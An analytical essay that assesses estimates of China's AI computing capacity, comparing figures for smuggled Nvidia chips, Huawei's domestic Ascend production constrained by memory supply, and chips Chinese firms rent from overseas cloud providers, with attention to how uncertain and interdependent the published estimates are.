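The news reports that Grunewald and Fist collected suggested an average of about 200 chips per dealer per year, which they used as the bottom of their range. At that average, 75 dealers would sell 15,000 chips, about an eighth as many. They had reasons to assume a higher average, since journalists had also described single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and large professional smugglers may well have kept out of the news. But they also acknowledged that reporters are more likely to hear about large orders, which is a reason to assume a lower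 one. The estimate can therefore vary eightfold depending on how an analyst weighs a handful of news stories.

Grunewald and Fist tried to check the market's size by searching three Chinese websites, and found 57 listings for servers with restricted chips and 75 for individual chips. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per individual-chip listing. If those averages hold for every listing, the total stock is around 98,000 chips. They call the data patchy and suspect that some listings are fake, and several sellers could have advertised the same chips. That makes the listings very weak evidence of the market's size, though they are good evidence that it exists.

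For April to July 2025, when the US had blocked H20 sales, Epoch AI assumed that the largest dealers could sell at a rate of up to 40,000 chips a year, because the Financial Times had reported that one company sold almost $400 million of chips in that period. Epoch AI also assumed that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through dealers, with an interval of 57 to 96 per cent, and scaled up the total to include chips that companies smuggle in for themselves. The resulting median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

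### Why the combined interval is narrower

Epoch AI averaged the two sets of results to get its headline figure of 660,000 H100e, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. Both sets include a few very high results, so averaging them raises the median. This puts the median closer to the resale figure, even though resale has less weight.

The combined interval starts at 290,000 H100e, higher than the lower limit of either calculation, because it averages results from both, and the two are rarely very low at once. Averaging justifies more confidence if the two calculations make unrelated errors, but here the errors are probably related to some extent. Five of the 12 diversion cases also serve as evidence about resale, and some of the chips that the Financial Times found on sale in 2025 may be the ones in the Supermicro indictment.

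Epoch AI could instead have used one of the two calculations, chosen at random, in each run. The lower limit would then have been between 180,000 and 230,000 H100e, and the upper limit between 1.6 million and 2.3 million. The choice also affects whether the results support Epoch AI's statement that the true total is almost certainly above 300,000. The combined result does, but the diversion results alone leave about a one in five chance that the total is lower, if they have the usual skewed shape.

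### Do the other estimates agree?

Grunewald and Fist estimated how many chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk used their figure and added its own estimate for 2025. The table gives medians with 90% intervals, as Epoch AI presented them for comparison.

| Period | Estimate | Chips | H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
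| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Total | ChinaTalk | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Total | Epoch AI | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The totals differ more in H100e than in chips because the analysts disagree about which models were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwell models such as the B200, which gives an average of 1.7 H100e per chip. ChinaTalk's average is 1.4. With that average, Epoch AI's 2025 figure would have been about 400,000 H100e instead of 480,000. ChinaTalk also points out that Nvidia won't service smuggled chips, so some of this compute may be hard to use in large clusters.

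Epoch AI notes that each median falls within the other estimates' intervals. This is only weak evidence that the estimates agree, because the intervals are so wide that any total between about 290,000 and 1.3 million H100e would fall inside both.

The three estimates also share much of their evidence, so they are closer to one estimate revised twice than to three separate measurements. ChinaTalk's 2024 figure is Grunewald and Fist's, with each chip counted as one H100e, and its 2025 simulation follows a similar method. Epoch AI's resale calculation reuses Grunewald and Fist's ranges for the number of dealers and sales per dealer. All three draw on the same few newspaper investigations. If the reporters found an unusually active part of the market, or missed the largest dealers, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction and still agree.

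ChinaTalk appears to have calculated its 90% interval by adding the lower limits for the two years (17,500 and 176,000) to get 193,500, and the upper limits (780,000 and 565,000) to get 1,345,000. This is correct only if an extreme figure in one year always comes with a figure at the same extreme in the other. Otherwise, the interval is too wide. The upper limit for 2024 is also higher than the one for 2025, although ChinaTalk believes that smuggling grew.

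Earlier forecasts are another reason for caution. In October 2023 CNAS guessed that hundreds of chips, or possibly a few thousand, would reach China that year. It thought a concerted effort had an even chance of bringing in more than 12,500 in 2024, but later estimated that 11 times that many arrived. Smuggling probably grew quickly after the US tightened the controls in October 2023, but journalists also began to look for it, and nobody can tell how much each contributed to the higher estimate.

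Grunewald and Fist also considered a method in which smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year through each, and send 40 to 99 per cent of them to China. They gave only a 20 per cent chance that smugglers were using it alongside small dealers in 2024. US officials suspect that Megaspeed did something much like this, though the company denies it. If the officials are right, the model behind the later estimates gave little weight to the method that can move the most chips.

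Others often leave out these doubts when they repeat the numbers. In October 2026, Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, a newsletter article from the research centre CSET, cited "one estimate" that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The article gives no range. The estimate could be Epoch AI's figure of 466,000 chips or ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100e, which is a different quantity.

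### A check from trade data

Customs records offer a check that does not depend on the newspaper investigations. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian figures for the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction, because smugglers have good reason to mislead Malaysian officials and much less reason to mislead Chinese ones.

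At the prices Epoch AI used for its alleged cases, the missing $3.2 billion would buy roughly 130,000 to 210,000 H100e, depending on the mix of chips. That amount, through one country alone, is a fifth to a third of Epoch's central estimate of the total, so a total in the low tens of thousands looks very unlikely.

The gap is not a direct count of smuggled chips, however. Importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going next, so legal sales of Malaysian-made servers through Hong Kong could produce the same gap. Customs codes also put AI servers and ordinary ones in the same category. The method could miss smuggled servers if the Chinese side recorded them as something else. Kondi (2026) likewise warns in *Covert Compute*, C4ADS's study of smuggling routes, that open records almost certainly understate the volume.

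### What has changed since April 2026

Epoch AI added its smuggling estimate to its chip ownership data on 30 April 2026. Since then, the evidence on one of the estimate's two largest cases has become much less clear.

Nvidia now says it visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the company's chips, according to Grunewald, though it hasn't said how many it found there. But two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. At a detection rate of 25 per cent, the estimate that starts from 150,000 H100e would fall from about 600,000 to 430,000 if every missing chip were found outside China.

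Other reports suggest a higher total. Grunewald cites two people who know a Megaspeed executive. They say she helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. It is unclear how many of these chips were among Megaspeed's own purchases. If they include all 50,000 of Megaspeed's missing chips, and the other 190,000 have not already been counted and are about as fast as an H100, the alleged total would rise by two thirds, from 282,000 to about 470,000 H100e.

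The figures for Megaspeed's imports are also still changing. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found imports from after Nvidia says it cut the company off. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* adds that Megaspeed has announced an audit of its stock, and that a Chinese national faces charges over 917 smuggled servers. At the usual eight chips per server, those would hold about 7,300 chips. A credible audit of Megaspeed would narrow the estimate more than dozens of cases that size.

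### What smuggling does to visibility

ChinaTalk's figures allow the fairest comparison between smuggled and legally purchased chips, because the same analyst produced both. The upper limit is 1.4 times the lower limit for legal purchases and seven times the lower limit for smuggled chips. In Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips, it is about five and a half times. The central figures for the two channels are similar, so smuggling adds far more uncertainty to any total.

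Almost all of this extra uncertainty comes from the US controls. Chinese law doesn't prohibit the sale of these chips, so without the controls Chinese companies could have ordered them openly and the sales would have appeared in Nvidia's revenue. Analysts would still have had to estimate China's share of worldwide sales, but their error would have been perhaps a fifth or a third, much smaller than the several-fold error in counts of smuggled chips.

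Some evidence suggests that the controls moved buyers directly from the official market to the unofficial one. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of chips into China between April and July 2025, while the US was blocking sales of the H20, and Epoch AI notes that unofficial demand seemed to fall when Washington first lifted the restriction. The effect is less clear after that, because Beijing began to limit H20 imports. Some H20s and H200s may since have entered unofficially to avoid Chinese restrictions, and American controls are not the only reason those chips are hard to count. American controls are still the main reason Blackwell chips are hard to count. Blackwell chips made up about 70 per cent of the compute smuggled in 2025, if half of the smuggled chips were B200s and the rest H100s.

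The US government probably knows more than these estimates suggest. Epoch AI's detection rate covers only cases that have become public, and BIS, for example, had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before the indictment appeared. But in 2025 Grunewald and Fist found that BIS did not have a clear idea of how much smuggling there was. It had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, and Chinese law and an agreement with Beijing reportedly limited what it could investigate inside China. Secret case files could raise the share of smuggling that officials have detected from a quarter to perhaps a half, but officials would still have to guess at the rest.

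## How well can China's own chip output be counted?

Analysts can count Chinese-made chips more precisely than smuggled ones because factories leave more traces than smugglers do. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese designers have supplied 904,000 H100e so far, with a 90% interval of 560,000 to 1.1 million. The upper limit is about twice the lower one, compared with three times for rented chips and seven times for smuggled chips. But more than three-quarters of the Chinese-designed compute comes from Huawei, which does not publish its chip sales, so analysts estimate them from what its suppliers can make.

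### From wafers to finished chips

A chip factory prints many copies of a processor on a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into pieces called dies, some of which are defective. A packaging plant mounts the working dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. The finished package is sold as a chip. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two dies of about 665 square millimetres each and 128 gigabytes of HBM, according to Epoch AI. At 16 gigabytes per stack, that is eight stacks.

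A shortage of either dies or memory limits output, so analysts do two calculations and take the lower result:

chips the dies allow = wafers × dies per wafer × share that work ÷ 2 × share that survive packaging

chips the memory allows = HBM stacks ÷ 8 × share that survive packaging

A standard 300-millimetre wafer holds about 80 dies of this size. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reported a Mizuho Securities estimate that the yield, the share of dies that work, was only about 30 per cent. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent survive packaging. If SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, devoted 5,000 wafers a month to the 910C, it would produce 4.8 million dies a year, of which 1.44 million would work. At two dies per chip, and after packaging losses, that would be enough for 576,000 finished chips.

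Memory supply sets a much lower limit. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts that CXMT, China's main memory maker, will produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. Those would fill 250,000 packages, of which 200,000 would be usable. The first row of the table uses these figures, and each later row changes one of them.

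| Assumption | Chips the dies allow | Chips the memory allows | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting figures | 576,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 50% of dies work, not 30% | 960,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 10,000 wafers a month, not 5,000 | 1,152,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 6 million HBM stacks, not 2 million | 576,000 | 600,000 | 576,000 |

Estimates of chip output depend most on the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). When memory is short, output nearly triples if the memory supply triples but doesn't rise if the number of wafers doubles. Patel and colleagues found the same on a larger scale. They thought Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had HBM for every advanced die, but only about 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone.

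If memory were plentiful, the result would depend on how many wafers Huawei gets, which is much harder for outsiders to know. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for at least 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, but SMIC chooses how to divide it between phone processors and AI chips. They also believe Huawei runs its own factories, which some reports suggested could together outproduce SMIC in 2026.

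Yield also changes from one model to the next, because a large die is more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model,

share that work = e^(−defects per unit of area × die area)

If 30 per cent of 665-square-millimetre dies work, about 48 per cent of 400-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect density. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so good dies per wafer would rise from 24 to about 69. Huawei made roughly this change with the Ascend 950, its main chip of 2026. An analyst who kept using the 910C's figures would underestimate how many good dies SMIC's wafers can produce by a factor of nearly three.

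### Parts from Taiwan and South Korea

In 2024 and 2025 Huawei relied heavily on stockpiled foreign parts. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in Taiwan, in violation of US controls, and China stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks. Samsung shipped 7 million of those stacks in the month between when the US announced its memory controls in December 2024 and when it began enforcing them.

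Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascend chips shipped in 2024, most of them single-die 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Allowing for packaging losses, those chips needed at most about 2.8 million dies. TSMC's dies alone could have covered both years' shipments, although Patel and colleagues believe that SMIC made some of the dies used. Even a perfect measure of SMIC's capacity could therefore have led to a badly wrong estimate of Huawei's output.

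Dies from abroad may still be reaching China. A July 2026 letter to BIS, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cites reporting that a loophole in the rules for chip factories "may be allowing an unknown number of high-end semiconductors to reach Beijing". If Chinese companies package those dies and sell them as their own, the domestic total will include them.

### Rival figures for 2025

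Published figures for 2025 range from 200,000 chips to 1.65 million. The lowest comes from Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, who told a House hearing in June 2025 that Huawei's Ascend production capacity would be "at or below 200,000" (quoted in Zafar, *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*). The highest comes from the market-research firm IDC, whose figures Reuters reported and Tom's Hardware repeated in *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, uses a median case and a deliberately high one.

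| Source | Figure for 2025 | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kessler | 200,000 or fewer | Huawei's capacity to make Ascend chips |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | Finished 910Cs |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | Finished 910Cs |
| Mizuho, in TechNode | 700,000 | Ascend chips shipped (a forecast) |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | Ascend chips produced |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Ascend chips shipped, with dies from TSMC or SMIC |
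| Patel and colleagues | Almost 2.5 million | Dies from SMIC alone, at two per 910C |
| IDC, in Tom's Hardware | 812,000 | Huawei AI chips shipped |
| IDC, in Tom's Hardware | 1.65 million | AI chips shipped by all Chinese makers |

Some of these figures are compatible. Huawei could have shipped about 800,000 chips while all Chinese makers together shipped 1.65 million, and SMIC could have made far more dies than Huawei could use with the memory it had.

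The 200,000 figure is harder to reconcile with the others. According to TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China's Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had used the same number a week before the hearing for China's advanced chips, such as those for AI training or smartphones. The number can't be right if it includes phone processors, because Huawei sells tens of millions of phones. Kessler applied it only to Ascend chips. He may have left out those with TSMC dies, but Patel and colleagues, who call the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark", thought SMIC could make enough dies for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs that year. To get as low as 200,000, Kessler would probably also have had to ignore the stockpiled memory.

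The agreement around 800,000 is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI compiles its Huawei figures from other analysts' estimates, so its 800,000 is not a separate measurement. McGuire chose 800,000 because he thought it was double the highest public estimate, although Patel and colleagues had published 805,000 three months earlier. He says SemiAnalysis estimated 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but that range is closer to its forecast for 2026. IDC's 812,000 may well be independent.

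IDC also seems to count a wider range of products than the others. It puts Nvidia's 2025 shipments to China at 2.2 million cards, but ChinaTalk estimates that China bought only 1.5 million H20s in the whole time they were on sale. IDC's total for Chinese makers may likewise include many weaker cards, so it is a poor measure of H100e.

### What changed in 2026

Official estimates changed a lot within six months. When the White House decided in December 2025 to allow H200 sales, its officials believed Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, according to a report cited by the House Select Committee on China (2025). Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* notes that Huawei was reportedly preparing to make 600,000. The die calculation gives roughly a few million if an analyst ignores memory. The committee's chairman asked the Commerce Department to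 explain the evidence.

Both official numbers suited US policy at the time. The low one supported the claim that the controls were working, and the high one made selling the H200 seem less risky. Neither shows that Washington had a precise count, even with intelligence that public analysts lack.

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, equal to 880,000 H100e. About half are Ascend 950PRs, which probably use memory that is slower but more plentiful than HBM. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models, which is one reason their forecast was so much lower. A supply bottleneck can therefore cap an estimate only if the manufacturer can't design around it.

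The rest of the estimate depends on how much foreign HBM Huawei had left. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of the 13 million stacks, subtracts what its earlier chips used, and finds enough for another 280,000 910Cs. A 70 per cent share would leave enough for 150,000, and a 90 per cent share enough for 410,000. The result is this sensitive to the assumed share because the remainder is the difference between two much larger quantities. Epoch AI then adds 150,000 910Cs to allow for HBM smuggled in 2025, a figure it describes as highly speculative.

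Revenue provides a rough check on chip counts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, the company was aiming for about 750,000 950PRs, the same number Epoch AI uses. If Huawei sold 1.5 million chips of all kinds for $12 billion, the average price would be $8,000. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the better version of the 950, so either Huawei must be selling its other chips very cheaply, or it expected to sell fewer than 1.5 million.

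Other analysts get lower totals. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would make 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States. Epoch AI's central figure is just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's output, but it falls to around 1 per cent if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM. The two estimates may therefore differ mainly because of their assumptions about foreign and slower memory.

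### What accounts and prospectuses contain

ChinaTalk is more confident in its domestic figure because of company reports. Some chip makers also plan to list on a stock exchange, and the prospectuses they must publish could show their revenue and shipments more clearly.

| Maker | Chips supplied so far | H100e |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei | 1,250,000 | 701,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
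| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
| Enflame, Iluvatar, Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren | 195,000 | 36,700 |

These documents help least with Huawei, which accounts for most of the compute. Huawei is not listed, so analysts have to estimate its Ascend volumes from suppliers and leaks. A prospectus can show how many chips Moore Threads or Biren has sold, but if ChinaTalk's figures for all five companies in the last row were off by half, its total would change by only 2 per cent. A 20 per cent error in its Huawei figure would change the total by 15 per cent.

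Listed companies leave out a lot as well. Cambricon's annual report for 2025 gives units made and sold only for all its product lines combined, so Epoch AI still has to estimate the number of AI chips from revenue. T-Head supplies Alibaba's own cloud business, and those sales don't appear in the group's consolidated accounts. The figures also go out of date quickly. ChinaTalk's counts for Iluvatar and several others stop in or around June 2025, so its total is probably a little low. ChinaTalk also omits makers such as Tsingmicro and Sunrise, which have each shipped at least 10,000 chips but publish no specifications.

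### Do the chips reach their stated speed?

ChinaTalk attributes much of the uncertainty in its estimate to the conversion into H100e, especially for Huawei's chips. It counts a 910C as 0.77 H100e based on the chip's rated speed. According to McGuire, DeepSeek researchers found that the 910C performed about 60 per cent as well as an H100. At that rate, the 650,000 910Cs in ChinaTalk's tally would equal 390,000 H100e instead of 499,000, lowering the domestic total by 12 per cent.

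The number format also affects the comparison. The 910C has no built-in support for FP8, the 8-bit format in which analysts usually rate the H100, so Epoch AI compares the two chips at 16 bits. A developer whose software uses FP8 on an H100 would have to run the 910C at 16 bits, and even at full rated speed it would deliver about 0.38 of the H100's performance.

Software can make a bigger difference than either adjustment. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with Huawei's engineers on hand, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips. However many Ascend chips it had, they provided no usable compute for that job. Chinese developers have since moved more work onto Ascend, and the software may improve, which would raise China's usable compute even if its chip count stayed the same.

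### Did the controls cause the drive for self-sufficiency?

Beijing wanted its own chips long before October 2022. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from a Washington think tank that supports the controls, cites the national chip investment fund of 2014 and Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015. SemiAnalysis' *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM* describes how CXMT, founded in 2016, grew with the help of patient state capital. Huawei released the first version of CANN, the software for its AI chips, in 2018. When Washington loosened the controls in December 2025, White House AI adviser David Sacks said China was rejecting the H200 in favour of domestic chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

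This is good evidence that China would have had an AI chip industry anyway, but much weaker evidence that it would have had as many customers. Nvidia still claimed 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the sanctions, years after the subsidies began. By 2025 its share had fallen to 55 per cent, and Chinese makers had 41 per cent. Tom's Hardware attributes part of the shift to the US ban of April 2025, which left buyers with few alternatives to Chinese chips. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) names both geopolitics and Beijing's self-reliance policy as causes.

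Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei's spending on chipmaking tools also rose sharply after the controls, from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024. The timing fits the AI chip controls, but some of the spending was probably a response to an earlier US measure. In 2020, Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC, mainly because of its telecoms business.

The controls have both helped and hindered Chinese chip output. Restrictions on Nvidia's chips gave Huawei customers, while restrictions on memory and tools limited what it could sell them. Patel and colleagues' forecasts of 5 million and 300,000 chips suggest how much the memory and tool restrictions could reduce output. Without any controls, Huawei might have made more chips than it does now, though it would have had to compete with Nvidia for buyers.

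The controls probably made Huawei's chips harder to count. Without them, Huawei could have gone on ordering dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung under its own name. Neither company publishes sales by customer, but both keep exact records and are in places that cooperate with Washington. The controls moved those orders to shell companies and Chinese factories. Beijing's own policy aimed to move this production to China eventually, so the US would have lost some of that visibility later anyway.

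### What suppliers and teardowns still reveal

Huawei's suppliers provide some of the best remaining evidence. Epoch AI takes the world supply of HBM and subtracts what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used. The unexplained share rose to about 38 per cent in the last quarter of 2024, when Chinese firms were reportedly stockpiling. That share also includes unsold memory and errors in the model, so it is better evidence that a stockpile existed than of how large it was.

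CoAsia and Faraday, two distributors of Samsung memory, publish their revenue every month. Analysts allege that both sold restricted HBM to China and treat sudden jumps in revenue as a sign of such sales. Epoch AI estimates the amount of memory from the excess revenue, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte. If the true price were $30, the same revenue would represent half as much memory. Patel and colleagues believe this trade stopped after they exposed it in early 2025, because the revenues returned to normal, but they do not rule out other routes.

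Toolmakers' accounts are more useful for estimating future production. Besi, a leading Dutch maker of machines that bond one die on top of another, reports its Chinese revenue every quarter. China's share of its sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter. Huawei does not plan to stack processor dies in its Ascend chips until 2030, so these figures may give years of warning, but they do not measure current chip output. EV Group, whose machines matter more for Huawei's plans, is private and publishes no such figures.

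Teardowns, in which engineers open a finished chip and identify its parts, show where the parts came from. In October 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights found TSMC dies and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in the 910C. This showed how much a chip presented as Chinese depended on foreign factories, but a few samples can't establish how many 910Cs contained foreign parts. Even if engineers opened five randomly chosen chips and found TSMC dies in all of them, SMIC could still plausibly have supplied up to 45 per cent of the total. Photographs can also help identify parts. Epoch AI argues that the 950PR uses slower memory than HBM, partly because the memory in a purported image of the chip sits too far from the processor to be HBM.

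As Chinese suppliers replace foreign ones, more of the evidence will have to come from China. CXMT resumed its stock market listing in May 2026 with updated filings, according to Global Times' *Two memory chipmakers push ahead with IPOs* (2026). Its accounts could make the memory calculation much more precise, but only if they separate HBM from ordinary memory.

The source of Huawei's newest high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is not yet clear. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC, will supply enough HBM for 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named its supplier. In December Huawei asked prospective buyers of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, to find their own HBM, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei claims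 it has designed its way around HBM*. If the buyers do, the memory will reach China through many companies instead of one, so the accounts of a few distributors will reveal much less about it.

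## Who can see the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad?

Nvidia openly sells the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, and the sales appear in its accounts, but the buyers are American, Japanese or Singaporean companies. Outsiders can therefore count these chips fairly well without knowing who uses them. The cloud companies that run the chips know who uses them because they bill those customers, so rented compute could be the easiest kind to measure. But ChinaTalk's estimate of it is still uncertain, with a 90% interval of 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e.

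### How a Chinese firm uses a chip in Malaysia

A customer who rents a chip sends code and data over a network to the data centre, which runs the code and sends back the results. ByteDance has used H100s in Malaysia this way since February 2025, when it began leasing servers from Aolani Cloud. According to The Decoder, investors including a Singaporean venture-capital firm set up Aolani in late 2023, with a holding company in the Cayman Islands. Aolani says its customers do not own the chips or have any claim to them.

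US law allowed Chinese firms to rent chips abroad. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre could therefore rent a Chinese firm the same chips that an exporter needed a licence to ship to that firm. An Nvidia spokesman said the rules permitted such clouds "by design".

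Some of the deals are very large. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment. At 2.5 H100e per chip, that is 37,500 H100e, about as much computing power as all the A800s China bought. Chinese customers have also reserved much of the capacity that cloud companies are building in Southeast Asia, on five- to seven-year contracts.

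### Who holds which records

In guidance from January 2025, BIS noted that different parties may own a data centre's building, guard it, own the chips inside it, control access to them over the network, and use the computing power. Each party keeps different records.

| Company | What its records show | What they may not show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chipmaker | Who ordered the chips | Who rents them |
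| Data-centre owner | Who leases the space and how much power they draw | Whose programs the machines run |
| Cloud provider | Which customer used how many chips, and for how long | Who is behind the customer, and what the work was for |
| Reseller | Who bought the computing time from it | Who owns that buyer |

The cloud provider has the most useful records. It usually bills by the chip-hour, one chip used for one hour, so anyone with the bills could work out how much compute a customer was using:

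average number of chips in use = chip-hours billed ÷ hours in the period

A customer billed for 7.2 million H100-hours in a 30-day month (720 hours) used an average of 10,000 H100s. Sales figures can't show how many chips are in use, because a purchased chip may be sitting in a warehouse.

However, the customer named on the bill may not be the one using the chips. TechRadar's *Banned Chinese firms are simply renting US cloud tech* cites a Financial Times report that Chinese AI groups under US sanctions gained access to American chips through intermediaries. The provider may also be hiding something, as US officials suspect Megaspeed of doing.

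The bigger obstacle is that providers have had no general duty to tell anyone about their Chinese customers. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute serves firms headquartered in China, and none would answer. It knows even less about neoclouds, smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. It had heard many stories of Chinese customers repeatedly asking neoclouds for compute, but could not find out how many neoclouds had agreed.

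Data centres abroad are much easier to identify than the firms renting chips in them. In early 2025, SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* tracked about 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity under construction in Malaysia, enough to run roughly 2 million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. The construction data gave little indication of how much of that capacity would serve Chinese firms. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* has the same limitation because it estimates who owns the world's AI chips, and the big cloud companies rent many of theirs to others.

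### How ChinaTalk reached a million

ChinaTalk estimated rented compute with a Monte Carlo simulation like the one it used for smuggling. In outline, it works as follows:

rented compute = (clusters built for Chinese firms + other known rentals) × multiplier for undiscovered rentals

The overseas clusters in ChinaTalk's estimate are mostly in Southeast Asia and include projects by ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. ChinaTalk gave narrow ranges to the few clusters with confirmed chip counts, such as those of the Chinese company INF Tech. It used tender documents and other reports to set ranges for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia. The median estimate was 1.026 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

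Oracle is building a cluster for ByteDance in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the most important unknown is how much of it was running when the rented compute was counted. One forecast is that the two companies' largest cluster in Southeast Asia will grow to the equivalent of perhaps 250,000 B300s, or about 625,000 H100s. That is more than the low end of ChinaTalk's range for all rented compute, so the total depends heavily on this one project.

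The multiplier accounts for unknown rentals, as the detection rate accounts for undetected smuggling, and it is just as hard to check. If known rentals came to 800,000 H100e, a multiplier of 1.2 would give a total of 960,000 and a multiplier of 1.6 would give 1.28 million. But known rentals are probably a larger share of all rentals than known smuggling cases are of all smuggling, because companies had no legal reason to hide rentals and a large cluster needs a building, a power supply and a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

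Chinese firms seem able to use this compute for large training runs. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have been training their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk also argues that Chinese firms probably can't do this, because of the delay in sending data between China and the data centre. That seems wrong, because nearly all of the urgent traffic in training passes between chips inside the data centre, and an engineer in Beijing can tolerate a short delay when starting a job. Delay would matter much more if a developer tried to spread one training run over several distant sites.

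### Two ways to check the figure

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, May 2026) tries to set limits on the total. For the upper limit, King starts with the roughly 20 million H100e of AI chips that American designers sold from 2022 through 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips leaves 16 million, and subtracting the compute set aside for leading American AI developers leaves 11 million. An adjustment for Nvidia's smaller customers seems to explain the remaining drop to about 9 million H100e that anyone could rent.

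The lower limit, 670,000 H100e, comes from rentals that journalists and companies have reported. King thinks the true figure is probably close to this limit, if the reports are accurate.

The 9 million figure is almost no help in estimating how much compute Chinese firms rent, because it includes the chips rented by every other cloud customer in the world. It is useful mainly for showing that an analyst would need to know the Chinese share. That share would have to be about 7 per cent to reach King's lower limit and 11 per cent to reach ChinaTalk's median. Each percentage point equals 90,000 H100e, more than two Tencent contracts, and the companies that could disclose the share won't do so.

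King's lower limit is also slightly higher than ChinaTalk's, even though it includes only known deals, most likely because some reported deals are for chips that were not yet running. Both analysts rely on much the same news stories, so their agreement on a figure between 670,000 and a million is not strong evidence that the range is correct.

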